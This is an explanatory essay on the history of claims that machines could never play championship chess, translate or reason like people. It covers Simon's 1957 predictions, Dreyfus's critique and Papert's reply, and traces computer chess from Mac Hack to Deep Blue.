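# AI capabilities that critics declared beyond machines, and what became of them

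## Four ways of saying that machines cannot do something

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that people do by thinking. Researchers have pursued it under that name since the mid-1950s, and for just as long, philosophers, linguists, mathematicians and some AI researchers have said that computers could not do certain things. Their examples included championship chess, translation, conversation in ordinary language, and commonsense reasoning, which means drawing the conclusions about objects, people and events that nearly every adult draws without effort.

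A claimed barrier is a capability that a named critic said machines could not have, in a stated sense and at a stated date. People still forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, will never arrive, and what became of these barriers is the nearest thing to a track record for that forecast. The record has to be read with care, because "machines cannot do this" has meant several different things and because the critics were usually answering someone who had promised a great deal.

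### The promises of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who had turned to computing, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Operations research, the mathematics of management decisions, had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most executive decisions involve ill-structured problems, which can't. A sick-leave policy, for example, is written in words, and no formula produces a good one. Simon and Newell thought computers would soon take on these problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking out a few promising steps when trying every step would take too long.

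Simon and Newell's evidence was a handful of programs, which they listed in passages that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. One program found proofs in mathematical logic, another had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, a third designed small electric motors, and a fourth played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A computer at the University of Illinois composed music. They warned that successful examples were "still very few".

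On that basis Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem". A computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording given in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". For a more distant "visible future", which he did not date, Simon predicted that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has ever taken on, which is in effect a forecast of AGI.

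The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print that it was "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell answered that they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. So when critics in the 1960s denied that computers could think as people do, they were denying a claim that two leaders of the field had made.

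### What kind of "cannot"

The most ambitious denial is that no machine could ever do the thing, even in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made such a claim in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), where he argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that "minds cannot be explained as machines". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle.

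In a narrower, method-bound claim, the critic holds that a certain kind of machine or program could not do the thing, but leaves open whether other kinds could. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher writing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, said that machines able to manage everyday informal tasks "could not be digital computers". He allowed that machines of a quite different design might eventually manage them.

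A critic who makes a time-bound claim says only that machines will not do something by a certain date, or in the foreseeable future. *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, the committee that advised the United States government on computer translation, said of machine translation of general scientific text that "none is in immediate prospect".

The weakest of these claims is the status report, a statement that machines have not yet done something, with no forecast. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", Dreyfus wrote in 1965. Later programs cannot make that sentence false, because it is about 1965. It might have been false when he wrote it, depending on what chess programs could do at the time. As the example shows, one author can make claims of different strengths in a single paper, so quoting a status report does not test the paper's stronger claims.

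The difference matters most when a machine succeeds. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Suppose four people had written about championship chess in 1965. The first, who said no machine would ever beat the champion, was wrong. The second said no program could do it by choosing moves as a grandmaster does, considering perhaps a hundred possibilities. Deep Blue did not refute that claim, because it won by searching through far more positions than any person could. The third, who said no computer would win before 1980, was right, and so was the fourth, who said only that no computer had won yet.

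In his obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet recalls that the result both pleased and disappointed Simon. His prediction had come true, thirty years late, but through brute force rather than the selective, humanlike search he had advocated for four decades.

### How the programs work

To understand method-bound claims, a reader needs to know roughly what the methods are. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach when Simon and Dreyfus were writing, consists of programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules that people wrote. In a magazine interview, Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), Simon explained one of his own programs, the General Problem Solver, with the example of getting to the airport. The program compares where it is with where it should be and finds a difference of twenty miles. It looks in its memory for something that reduces differences of that kind and finds a taxi.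 Someone must call the taxi, so calling becomes the next problem, and so on. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from numerical weights, which nobody writes by hand. In training, the network gives an answer to an example, and a procedure measures how far that answer is from the right one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This cycle repeats over a very large number of examples. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, where the right answer is whatever comes next in the text. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

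A critic who said that rules written by people could never capture some skill made no claim about neural networks, but one who said that digital computers could never have that skill did, because nearly all neural networks run on digital computers. Much of the argument over whether particular critics turned out right is about which of these two claims they wrote.

### Fallen, standing, untestable

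A claimed barrier has fallen if a machine has shown the capability at the level claimed, and is standing if no machine has. It is untestable if no observable performance would settle the matter. These verdicts describe the barrier, not whether the critic was right. A committee that says good machine translation is nowhere near can be right even if the barrier falls decades later.

A claim marked "standing" may still be refuted later. Statisticians call a case censored when its outcome is still open at the time someone reads the record. Championship chess was a censored case in 1996, and a scorer would have been right to mark it as standing. Claims of principle are hard to score for this reason, because a single success refutes them but only a sound argument, not the passage of time, could confirm them. A time-bound claim with a date can be marked right or wrong once the date has passed.

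A good example of the untestable kind came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson in 1949. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A machine might write the sonnet, but the text would not show what had caused it. The mathematician Alan Turing responded in Turing (1950), the paper that proposed judging machines by typed conversation. He replied that by Jefferson's standard, nobody can be sure that any other person thinks either. He suggested questioning the sonnet writer, as in an oral exam, about why the poem says "a summer's day" rather than "a spring day" or "a winter's day". Jefferson's claim becomes testable if he would accept good answers as evidence, but if no answer would satisfy him, it stays untestable and is no longer a prediction about what machines will do.

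Claims also differ in the level of performance they require. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player at chess on a reduced board, and Deep Blue's match came forty-one years later. The date when computers "could play chess" falls somewhere in that interval, depending on the level chosen, and that choice can decide whether a claim was right. A claim should be judged by the level its author's words imply. Simon chose the best human in the world. Dreyfus's status report was about amateurs, though he also wanted programs for specialised jobs such as motor design "tested against human professionals". For translation, the ALPAC committee described the goal as English text that a reader could not tell from an American scientist's own, which is a professional standard.

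Many critics named a task but no level of performance. The most reasonable reading is then the level of an ordinary competent adult, since someone who says that machines cannot use language is presumably comparing them with people in general. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complained in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that people discussing creativity jump straight to Einstein and Beethoven, when nobody yet understands how ordinary people write ordinary symphonies. Simon told Stewart much the same about Mozart. Their complaint is fair, since most people would fail a test that only Mozart passes, but Simon himself had chosen the highest level of performance as the standard for chess and theorems.

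### Moving the bar, in both directions

AI researchers have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. This is now called the AI effect, and a common joke defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Turing noticed an early form of it when he wrote that people who are told how a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things will think the method "really rather base". Simon complained that people reply "But can it do hopscotch?" when they are told that a computer plays pretty good chess.

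The complaint about moving goalposts is fair against anyone who named chess as the test and then withdrew it. It is less fair against critics as a group, because a critic who never thought chess required much intelligence could be unimpressed by Deep Blue without changing position. Not every objection to a method is an evasion, either. Even Simon, who was on the machine's side, was disappointed by brute force.

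Enthusiasts have faced the reverse charge, that they lower their standards until their programs meet them, and Dreyfus collected examples. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". The program had proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a theorem every beginner in geometry learns, and Dreyfus traced the "new" proof to Pappus, around the year 300. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw described a chess program as not yet fully debugged but good in the opening. A year later the philosopher Michael Scriven told a symposium that "machines are already capable of a good game". In October 1960 the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

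In 1994 Simon told Stewart that all of his predictions except the one about chess had come true within the ten years, and that on chess he was off "by a factor of four". He said the music prediction had come true because he had played recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians, without identifying them, and the musicians found the pieces aesthetically interesting. His 1957 prediction had required acceptance by critics and *considerable* aesthetic value. He also granted that one could quibble over the word "most" in the prediction about psychology, and he did not name the important theorem in the interview. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make the same predictions again. That is hard to accept by the original wording,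 because chess missed its date and music passes only on a softer test than the one he had announced.

### Turing's list

In 1950, Turing made the first collection of things that machines supposedly could never do. He drew its sixteen items from objections that people made to him in the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". They included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. All sixteen are claims of principle, but only some can be tested. An examiner can check whether a machine uses words properly, but whether it enjoys strawberries depends on what it feels, as in Jefferson's objection about the sonnet. Turing thought that many of the objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise.

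Turing answered some of these objections directly. He argued that machines could make mistakes, because one programmed to pass for a person would put errors into its arithmetic on purpose, and one that drew general conclusions from evidence would sometimes draw false ones. He thought the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour was really about their limited storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

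Turing's explanation of where the list came from is more useful than his individual replies. People have seen thousands of machines, he wrote, each of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and they conclude that machines must be like that. English children decide in the same way that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A sound description of existing machines had become a claim about what machines can do in principle, without any argument for the change. Turing saw the same thing happen to a remark by Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing that particular machine, on the evidence she had. Later objectors turned her remark into the doctrine that no machine can ever do anything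 new.

Minsky made a related point when he distinguished what is impossible for a machine from what a person finds hard to imagine it doing. This distinction does not answer every critic, because some gave reasons for their claims. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for the items on his list, but fifteen years later Dreyfus supported his own claims with nearly ninety pages of argument.

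## Dreyfus's argument and his table of programmable activities

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew out of an informal talk that Dreyfus gave at RAND in August 1964. He examined four fields of research: game playing, problem solving, translation, and the recognition of patterns such as printed letters. In the first three he found early success followed by a slowdown. Pattern recognition had started late and, in his view, soon stalled. Researchers saw such slowdowns as a normal part of working on hard problems. Dreyfus thought that people avoid these difficulties altogether by using abilities that a digital computer doesn't have, and he spent most of the paper trying to describe those abilities.

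### Three things that people do

Fringe consciousness is awareness of things a person isn't attending to. Dreyfus took the idea from the psychologist William James and gave the example of a ticking clock that people notice only when it stops. He thought chess players depend on fringe consciousness. In one of Newell and Simon's experiments, a player who was thinking aloud remarked that an enemy rook was undefended, then began working out how to win it. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that a human player examines fewer than a hundred positions per move, which leaves little room for finding the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. Dreyfus concluded that the player had dimly taken in the whole board, and that this had made one part of it look interesting. He called this "zeroing in" and said that programs could do only the explicit analysis that follows, which he called "counting out".

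People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver with those of a person thinking aloud while solving the same logic exercise. The person applied two forms of a rule at once, while the program applied them one at a time. The person also later corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon conceded that "nothing exists in the program that corresponds to this". For a separate planning program, they and Shaw had sorted twelve logical operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had done this sorting themselves before the program ran, and that the sorting was the part that took insight.

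Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to leave a meaning vague and make it only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" may mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. Neither listener needs a definition of "near". Dreyfus thought that recognising a style or a face takes all three abilities. Someone can identify an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if no list of features fits every Cézanne.

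Much of this evidence describes what thinking is like for the person doing it. Brey (2001) traces Dreyfus's critiques to phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from first-person experience and that few people at the time connected with technology.

### Three dead ends for a machine

The other main premise concerns the machine. A digital computer represents everything by separate states, such as a switch that is on or off, whereas an analogue device such as a slide rule uses a quantity that varies continuously. Dreyfus inferred that a digital computer can handle only data that are discrete (cut into separate items) and determinate (each item has one fixed meaning). He then argued that a machine restricted to such data must fail at everyday tasks in one of three ways.

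One danger is an infinite progression of facts. A person betting on a horse looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A machine that examines every fact that might matter never finishes, and one that rules some out in advance will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Picking extra facts at random doesn't help, because someone would first have to supply an endless list to pick from.

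Dreyfus argued that problem-solving programs risk an infinite regress of plans. A program facing a messy problem needs a plan that separates the essential from the inessential. A second program written to produce that plan would have to make the same distinction, so it would need a plan of its own, and so on until a human programmer steps in. Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they start with a vague sense that something is wrong and discover what they needed only when they find what relieves it.

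Interpreting language can become circular. In the riddle "What has a bed but never sleeps, and a mouth but never eats?", the bed could be furniture, a patch of flowers or the bottom of a river, and the mouth could belong to a face, a cave or a river. Each word gets its meaning partly from the other, so a machine that must settle the meaning of every word before it can settle any would loop forever. A person leaves both meanings open until they think of "river", which fits both. Dreyfus saw the same circularity in attempts to define "danger" for a chess program.

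He also saw a serious objection to his own argument. The brain is a physical object. If equations describe it and a digital computer can solve them, the computer can in principle produce whatever behaviour the brain produces. Dreyfus accepted this, but replied that nobody knew the equations and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. He added that a computer simulating the brain would be processing information about chemistry, not about the things people think about, so its success would not show that people think in digital steps.

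Dreyfus's concession that a digital computer could simulate a brain makes his claim hard to classify. He often wrote as if computers were limited in principle, for instance when he said that the digital computer "by definition lacks" ambiguity tolerance. But after that concession, the barrier to intelligent *behaviour* could only be practical, a matter of the methods and computing power that anyone was likely to have.

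### The table, activity by activity

Dreyfus used these arguments to sort intelligent activities into four areas. He expected digital computers to succeed in two, to make limited progress in one, and to fail completely in the one that covers most of daily life. The table below is a condensed version of his.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Open to digital computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context are irrelevant; people learn it by repetition | The game Geography, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation, rigid patterns recognised by reflex | Yes |
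| Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and don't depend on context; people learn it by rule | Nim, checkers, combinatory problems, theorems in decidable mathematics, a typed page | Yes |
| Complex formal | Formal in principle, but too large to calculate out in practice | Chess, go, complex combinatory problems, theorems in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | "To only a small extent" |
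| Non-formal | Depends on meaning and context that nobody has made explicit; people learn it from examples | Riddles, unstructured problems, translation of natural language, varied and distorted patterns | No |

In Geography, each player names a country that begins with the last letter of the previous one. A branch of mathematics is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle every statement in it.

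Computers can do all the associationistic and simple formal activities, as Dreyfus expected. A program can win at Geography by searching a list, get through a maze by trial and error, look up words one by one, and match a fixed pattern. It can also play nim perfectly and checkers better than any person, solve small combinatory puzzles, prove theorems in elementary logic, and read a typed page. The claimed barriers are in the other two areas of his table.

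| Activity | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Chess and go | Fallen: programs beat the best human players |
| Complex combinatory problems | Fallen: programs plan routes and timetables far too large to enumerate |
| Theorems in undecidable mathematics | Fallen: AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open |
| Complex patterns in noise | Fallen: neural networks pick out speech in noisy recordings |
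| Riddles | Fallen at the level of an ordinary adult |
| Unstructured problems | Fallen for many problems posed in writing; standing for the full range that daily life presents |
| Translation of natural language | Fallen for everyday prose, at the level of a competent bilingual adult |
| Varied and distorted patterns | Fallen: neural networks read handwriting and recognise objects from unusual angles |

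For the area that includes riddles, Dreyfus wrote "None" under "kinds of program". He named no level of performance, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary adult. The riddle about the river is a poor test because it is old, and the answer may have been in a large language model's training text. A new riddle, such as "What eats secrets and leaves ribbons?" (a paper shredder), is a better test. The solver has to see that the eating is not literal, that the secrets are on paper and that the ribbons are strips, and nobody has written down which facts about offices matter. Large language models now solve new riddles of this sort and can explain why the answer fits, though they miss some hard ones, as people do.

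To answer a riddle, the model combines the words through many layers of arithmetic, using weights set in training. It doesn't search a list of facts about beds, mouths or shredders. Each step of the arithmetic is as discrete and determinate as Dreyfus said a digital computer's steps must be.

Machines cannot yet do everything in this area. Dreyfus included in it "all our everyday activities in indeterminate situations", and many of those, such as tidying a stranger's kitchen, require physical skill as well as language.

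### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the most detailed early answer. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, furiously attacked the paper as irresponsible and Dreyfus as technically incompetent, but he also made good arguments.

The best of them concerns the circle of contexts. Papert offered two equations:

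x + y = 101
x − y = 99

In each equation, finding x requires knowing y, and finding y requires knowing x, so by Dreyfus's reasoning the problem should have no solution. But adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. While a program solves them, "x" is a definite symbol whose numerical value is still undetermined. Dreyfus confused having a definite symbol with having a definite value. A computer needs definite symbols, but their values don't have to be specified at the start. The river riddle likewise has two clues that a solver must satisfy jointly.

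Papert accused Dreyfus of committing what he called the superhuman human fallacy in the racetrack example. A machine that leaves out some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, but so will any other human. People at the track don't consider infinitely many facts either, and most of them have never thought about goldenrod. The argument proves at most that no finite machine is infallible, and a machine doesn't need to be infallible to match ordinary human competence.

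Papert called another mistake the unthinkable fallacy, which is treating one's own failure to imagine a procedure as evidence that none exists. Dreyfus had assumed that a computer must go through a long list item by item, although a person can find a number in a telephone directory without reading it from the front. Dreyfus had also discussed the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look shorter. He wrote that a machine scanning the lines point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal". Papert replied that some existing programs erred in the same direction as people, because a program has to look at the space around a line to find it.

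Papert's complaint about numbers applies to Dreyfus's table, which classed checkers as simple formal partly because a program could explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With only five legal moves in each position, looking twenty moves ahead means examining 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. At a million sequences a second, a computer would need three years to choose one move. Checkers and chess therefore differed in degree, and where the line between them fell depended on the machine's speed. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade.

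These replies refute several steps in Dreyfus's argument, but they don't show that anyone in 1968 knew how to do what he said was impossible. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in speech, vision and language. The programs he cited worked in narrow settings. One solved algebra problems stated in English, and another separated a line drawing of blocks into objects.

His own forecast was only partly right. He expected intelligence to come from large amounts of knowledge and definable operations on it, which would require big, expensive systems. He mocked "romantic" researchers who hoped it would emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. Large language models needed the enormous capacity he called for, but they also start from random weights and organise themselves in training.

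### Whether neural networks vindicated Dreyfus

Dreyfus's defenders say that he was attacking symbolic AI, and that AI succeeded once researchers gave up on written rules. They can point to his table, where people learn non-formal activities from examples and follow them "intuitively without appeal to rules". Researchers train neural networks on examples too. Defenders can also point to his use of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and whose individual components did not carry out simple, easily described functions. This is a fair description of a neural network as a whole, though each of its units does something very simple.

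The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* contrasts his early reception, which included ridicule, with the later success of neural networks. It quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who judged that time has proved "some of Dreyfus's comments" accurate and perceptive, and Dreyfus himself, who said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

His opponents answer that neural networks run on the kind of machine he ruled out in 1965, when he wrote that what was needed "could not be digital computers". In his summary he said that significant progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only prototype was the human brain. Dreyfus repeated the point two years later in an article that Papert quotes, explaining that he was ruling out intelligent behaviour only in "a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". A review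 of his later book in The New York Review of Books took "computers" to mean digital machines, as the reviewer said Dreyfus had done throughout.

Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device, including the brain, but he dismissed such simulation as unworkable. A defender could count a neural network running on a digital computer as a simulated machine of the new kind, which fits the concession but not the use Dreyfus made of it. Asked by Dreyfus himself, the question of what researchers could do in the meantime got the answer "Nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent." He recommended that people and computers work together, with the person zeroing in and the machine counting out. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had been working since the late 1950s on networks that learned to tell patterns apart, but Dreyfus did not discuss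 him in the 1965 paper.

Dreyfus changed his claim as he restated it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he still expected the solution to come from "nondigital automata", but now argued that these automata would need bodies. He moved non-formal activities to the end of the table, then warned that even this order was misleading, because non-formal activities were more primitive than formal ones and not just a further step in complexity. For non-formal activities, he wrote, it was "impossible in principle to use discrete techniques to reproduce directly adult behavior".

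The words "directly" and "adult" limited Dreyfus's main argument to programs that start fully formed, which excludes trained networks. This makes the 1972 version easier to defend than the 1965 one. Dreyfus also asked whether a computer might begin like a child and learn its way to intelligence. He said the question went beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the time, but he was doubtful because he thought learning needs the same human abilities as mature intelligence.

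By the late 1980s Dreyfus was writing at length about neural networks. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart presented brain modelling as the rival to symbolic AI and traced it back to Rosenblatt. They had come to this approach late. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they had needed an alternative to rules and suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus admitted that this idea was vague and implausible. He compared himself and his brother, when the neural-network researchers arrived, to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who climbs out of a manhole holding a red flag just as a crowd of revolutionaries comes past.

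In the 1992 introduction, Dreyfus took a different and much more careful position than his original one. His target was now "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the philosopher John Haugeland's name for the attempt to produce intelligence from facts and rules. He called neural networks an "alternative way of using computers" and said that digital machines could simulate them. He described his work since 1965 as a series of attempts to justify one intuition, that the rule-based programme would eventually fail. He also gave up any claim to have proved it impossible, writing that "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof".

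Dreyfus also did not predict that neural networks would succeed. He asked whether their early results would generalise, or whether researchers were building their hopes on isolated successes, as their predecessors had in the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argued that AI work inspired by Martin Heidegger, one of the philosophers he had himself drawn on, had failed because it was not Heideggerian enough. He thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain as a constantly changing physical system was more promising. But he held that a machine would also need something like a human body and human needs before things could matter to it as they do to people.

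Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, the dominant method in AI when he wrote. Nobody has written a set that can handle riddles, conversation and everyday problems as an adult does. His broader claim, that no digital computer could manage such activities, has proved false for riddles and much else that people do with words. Papert identified the flaw in 1968. A network's weights and calculations are all definite numbers, but no single number has to represent a fact or a definition, and the machine can leave the meaning of "bed" open until it has read the rest of the riddle.

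## Chess and Go

Dreyfus did not write that no chess program could beat a ten-year-old, though writers on computer chess often say he thought so. In *MacHack Attack*, billwall writes that Dreyfus asserted in 1965 that no program "could defeat even a 10-year-old child at chess". Dreyfus had reported that a ten-year-old beat a program in 1960 and that no program could play "even amateur chess", and the misquotation merges these two reports into a forecast. Alvin Toffler made a similar change in *Future Shock*, turning the remark about amateurs into a claim that no computer would ever play at that level.

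The remark was roughly right about 1965. Dreyfus took the word "mediocre" from Newell, Shaw and Simon's own assessment of three programs. He complained that in nine years programs had only gone from playing badly on a 36-square board to playing badly on a 64-square one. But he also quoted their opinion that a 1957 IBM program had played two "passable amateur games", so the meaning of "amateur" varied even within his own paper.

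### The argument about danger

Dreyfus had an argument of principle about chess. He conceded that a machine could in theory calculate every possible game to its end, but there are far too many games to do this in practice. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) assumes 38 legal moves in a typical position and a game of 84 moves, counting both players', which gives 38⁸⁴ possible sequences, or about 10¹³³. A program must therefore stop early and judge the positions it has reached, and Dreyfus thought it would fail at this.

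Dreyfus's example was "danger". Whether an attacked piece is in danger depends on whether another piece defends it, and on whether capturing it would expose the attacker to a check or a forced mate. If the players are trading pieces, it also matters who is ahead, what stage the game has reached and who has the initiative. A more refined definition has to take in more of the board. Eventually it will use notions such as "forced mate", whose own definitions depend on which pieces are in danger, and the program will loop. The limits of such a program then become, he wrote, "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". A programmer can avoid the loop by fixing a simple definition in advance, but then the machine will play crudely. Human players avoid it because they make "danger" only as precise as the current move requires.

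Dreyfus himself pointed out a gap in the argument. He said it was not clear how complete a definition of danger a program would need to play good chess, "or even mediocre chess". The loop doesn't matter if a crude definition is enough to win.

Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. The factorial of 3 is 3 times the factorial of 2, which is 2 times the factorial of 1, which is 1 times the factorial of 0, which is 1 by definition. The calculation ends because each step refers to a smaller number. Danger in chess can be defined the same way. A knight is in danger if the opponent can take it and still be ahead after the best reply. Whether the opponent is still ahead depends on what is in danger in the next position, which depends on the position after that. The chain ends when the program reaches a set depth and counts the pieces.

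### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, began writing the chess program Mac Hack in November 1966, eleven months after Dreyfus's paper. His thesis adviser, Minsky, told him there was little hope of progress, so AI's critics were not the only pessimists about chess. Mac Hack used about fifty rules of thumb to pick out plausible moves. It considered 15 moves at each of the first two steps and fewer after that, so a search five steps deep had 127,575 sequences, compared with 79 million if it had considered 38 moves at every step.

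In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. Papert wrote that the machine had won "effortlessly", but Simon, who watched, described "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", in an account that billwall quotes. Dreyfus had found a way to win Mac Hack's queen, but the program kept him in check until it could force an exchange of queens, and it later mated him in the middle of the board. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, describes Dreyfus as a beginner, though he called himself a rank amateur.

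By the end of 1968, the program Mac Hack was playing amateur chess by any reasonable definition. Its tournament results are better evidence of this than a win against a beginner. In its first tournament, in January 1967, it drew one game and lost four. That spring it beat a player rated 1510, and by the end of the following year it was rated 1529, slightly above the United States Chess Federation average of about 1500.

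The newsletter of a computing society's AI group printed the 1967 game with no comment except Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about the sentence itself, but Papert fairly asked whether it was a "mere" statement of fact. Dreyfus had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that AI had stalled and that digital computers were near their limit, and three years later chess programs no longer supported that argument.

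The next well-known assessment came from the mathematician James Lighthill, whose July 1972 survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). His account of computer chess was fair for 1972. He judged that the best programs had reached "experienced amateur standard", about the level of English county club players, and that masters beat them easily. He credited the programs' strength to people, because programmers had built the formula for judging positions entirely from human knowledge of chess, and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. He added that programs that learned were not then considered applicable to chess.

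In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Others, including Papert, joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes grew to £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ to 1½, losing one game. He had gone further in 1976, writing that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

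Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who thought that machines could in principle be intelligent, asked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He accepted that a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but thought it would need general intelligence first. Such programs would be "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

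Garry Kasparov, the best human player, was just as confident. In 1985 he played 32 computers at once and beat them all. In a 1989 interview, translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, he called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!" and said he would never lose to a computer. By 1996 he was less certain. According to Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), he told the editors of a book of predictions that a computer would not become world champion until at least 2010, or "maybe never". He beat Deep Blue 4–2 that year. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that he then told his introductory AI students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

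In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch in New York by 3½ to 2½, eight years after Kasparov's "never" and twenty-one years after Levy's remark about science fiction. The win also disproved Hofstadter's claim, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind. After Kasparov lost a game to the earlier version in February 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He moved the goalpost, but to his credit he did so openly and admitted that he had been wrong.

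### Why the loop did not stop the machines

Chess programs of Deep Blue's kind use a procedure called minimax. The program lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on to a chosen depth. It then scores every final position, in the simplest version by counting material, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a knight and one for a pawn. Working backwards, the program assumes that the opponent will always choose the move with the lowest score and that it will itself choose the one with the highest. If the opponent can win a knight, the score drops by three a move or two later, so the program avoids the danger without having a definition of it.

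Search also handles the complications that worried Dreyfus. He had noted that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program assumed there were no pins or discovered attacks when it estimated the outcome of an exchange. A searching program doesn't need that assumption, because it plays out the exchange and any pin or discovered attack affects the result. The remaining risk is that the search will stop halfway through an exchange, after one side has taken a queen but before the other has recaptured. Programmers dealt with this by extending the search until no important captures were left.

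A program that looks *d* moves ahead, counting both sides, must examine about *bᵈ* final positions if each position offers *b* legal moves. Dreyfus thought that every known way of reducing this number either threw out some good moves or failed to control its growth. Alpha-beta pruning, which programmers were already using when he wrote, throws out only moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it level at worst. It then turns to move B and loses a rook to the first reply it examines. B is therefore worse than A whatever the other replies are, so the program skips them. It still chooses a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would have found.

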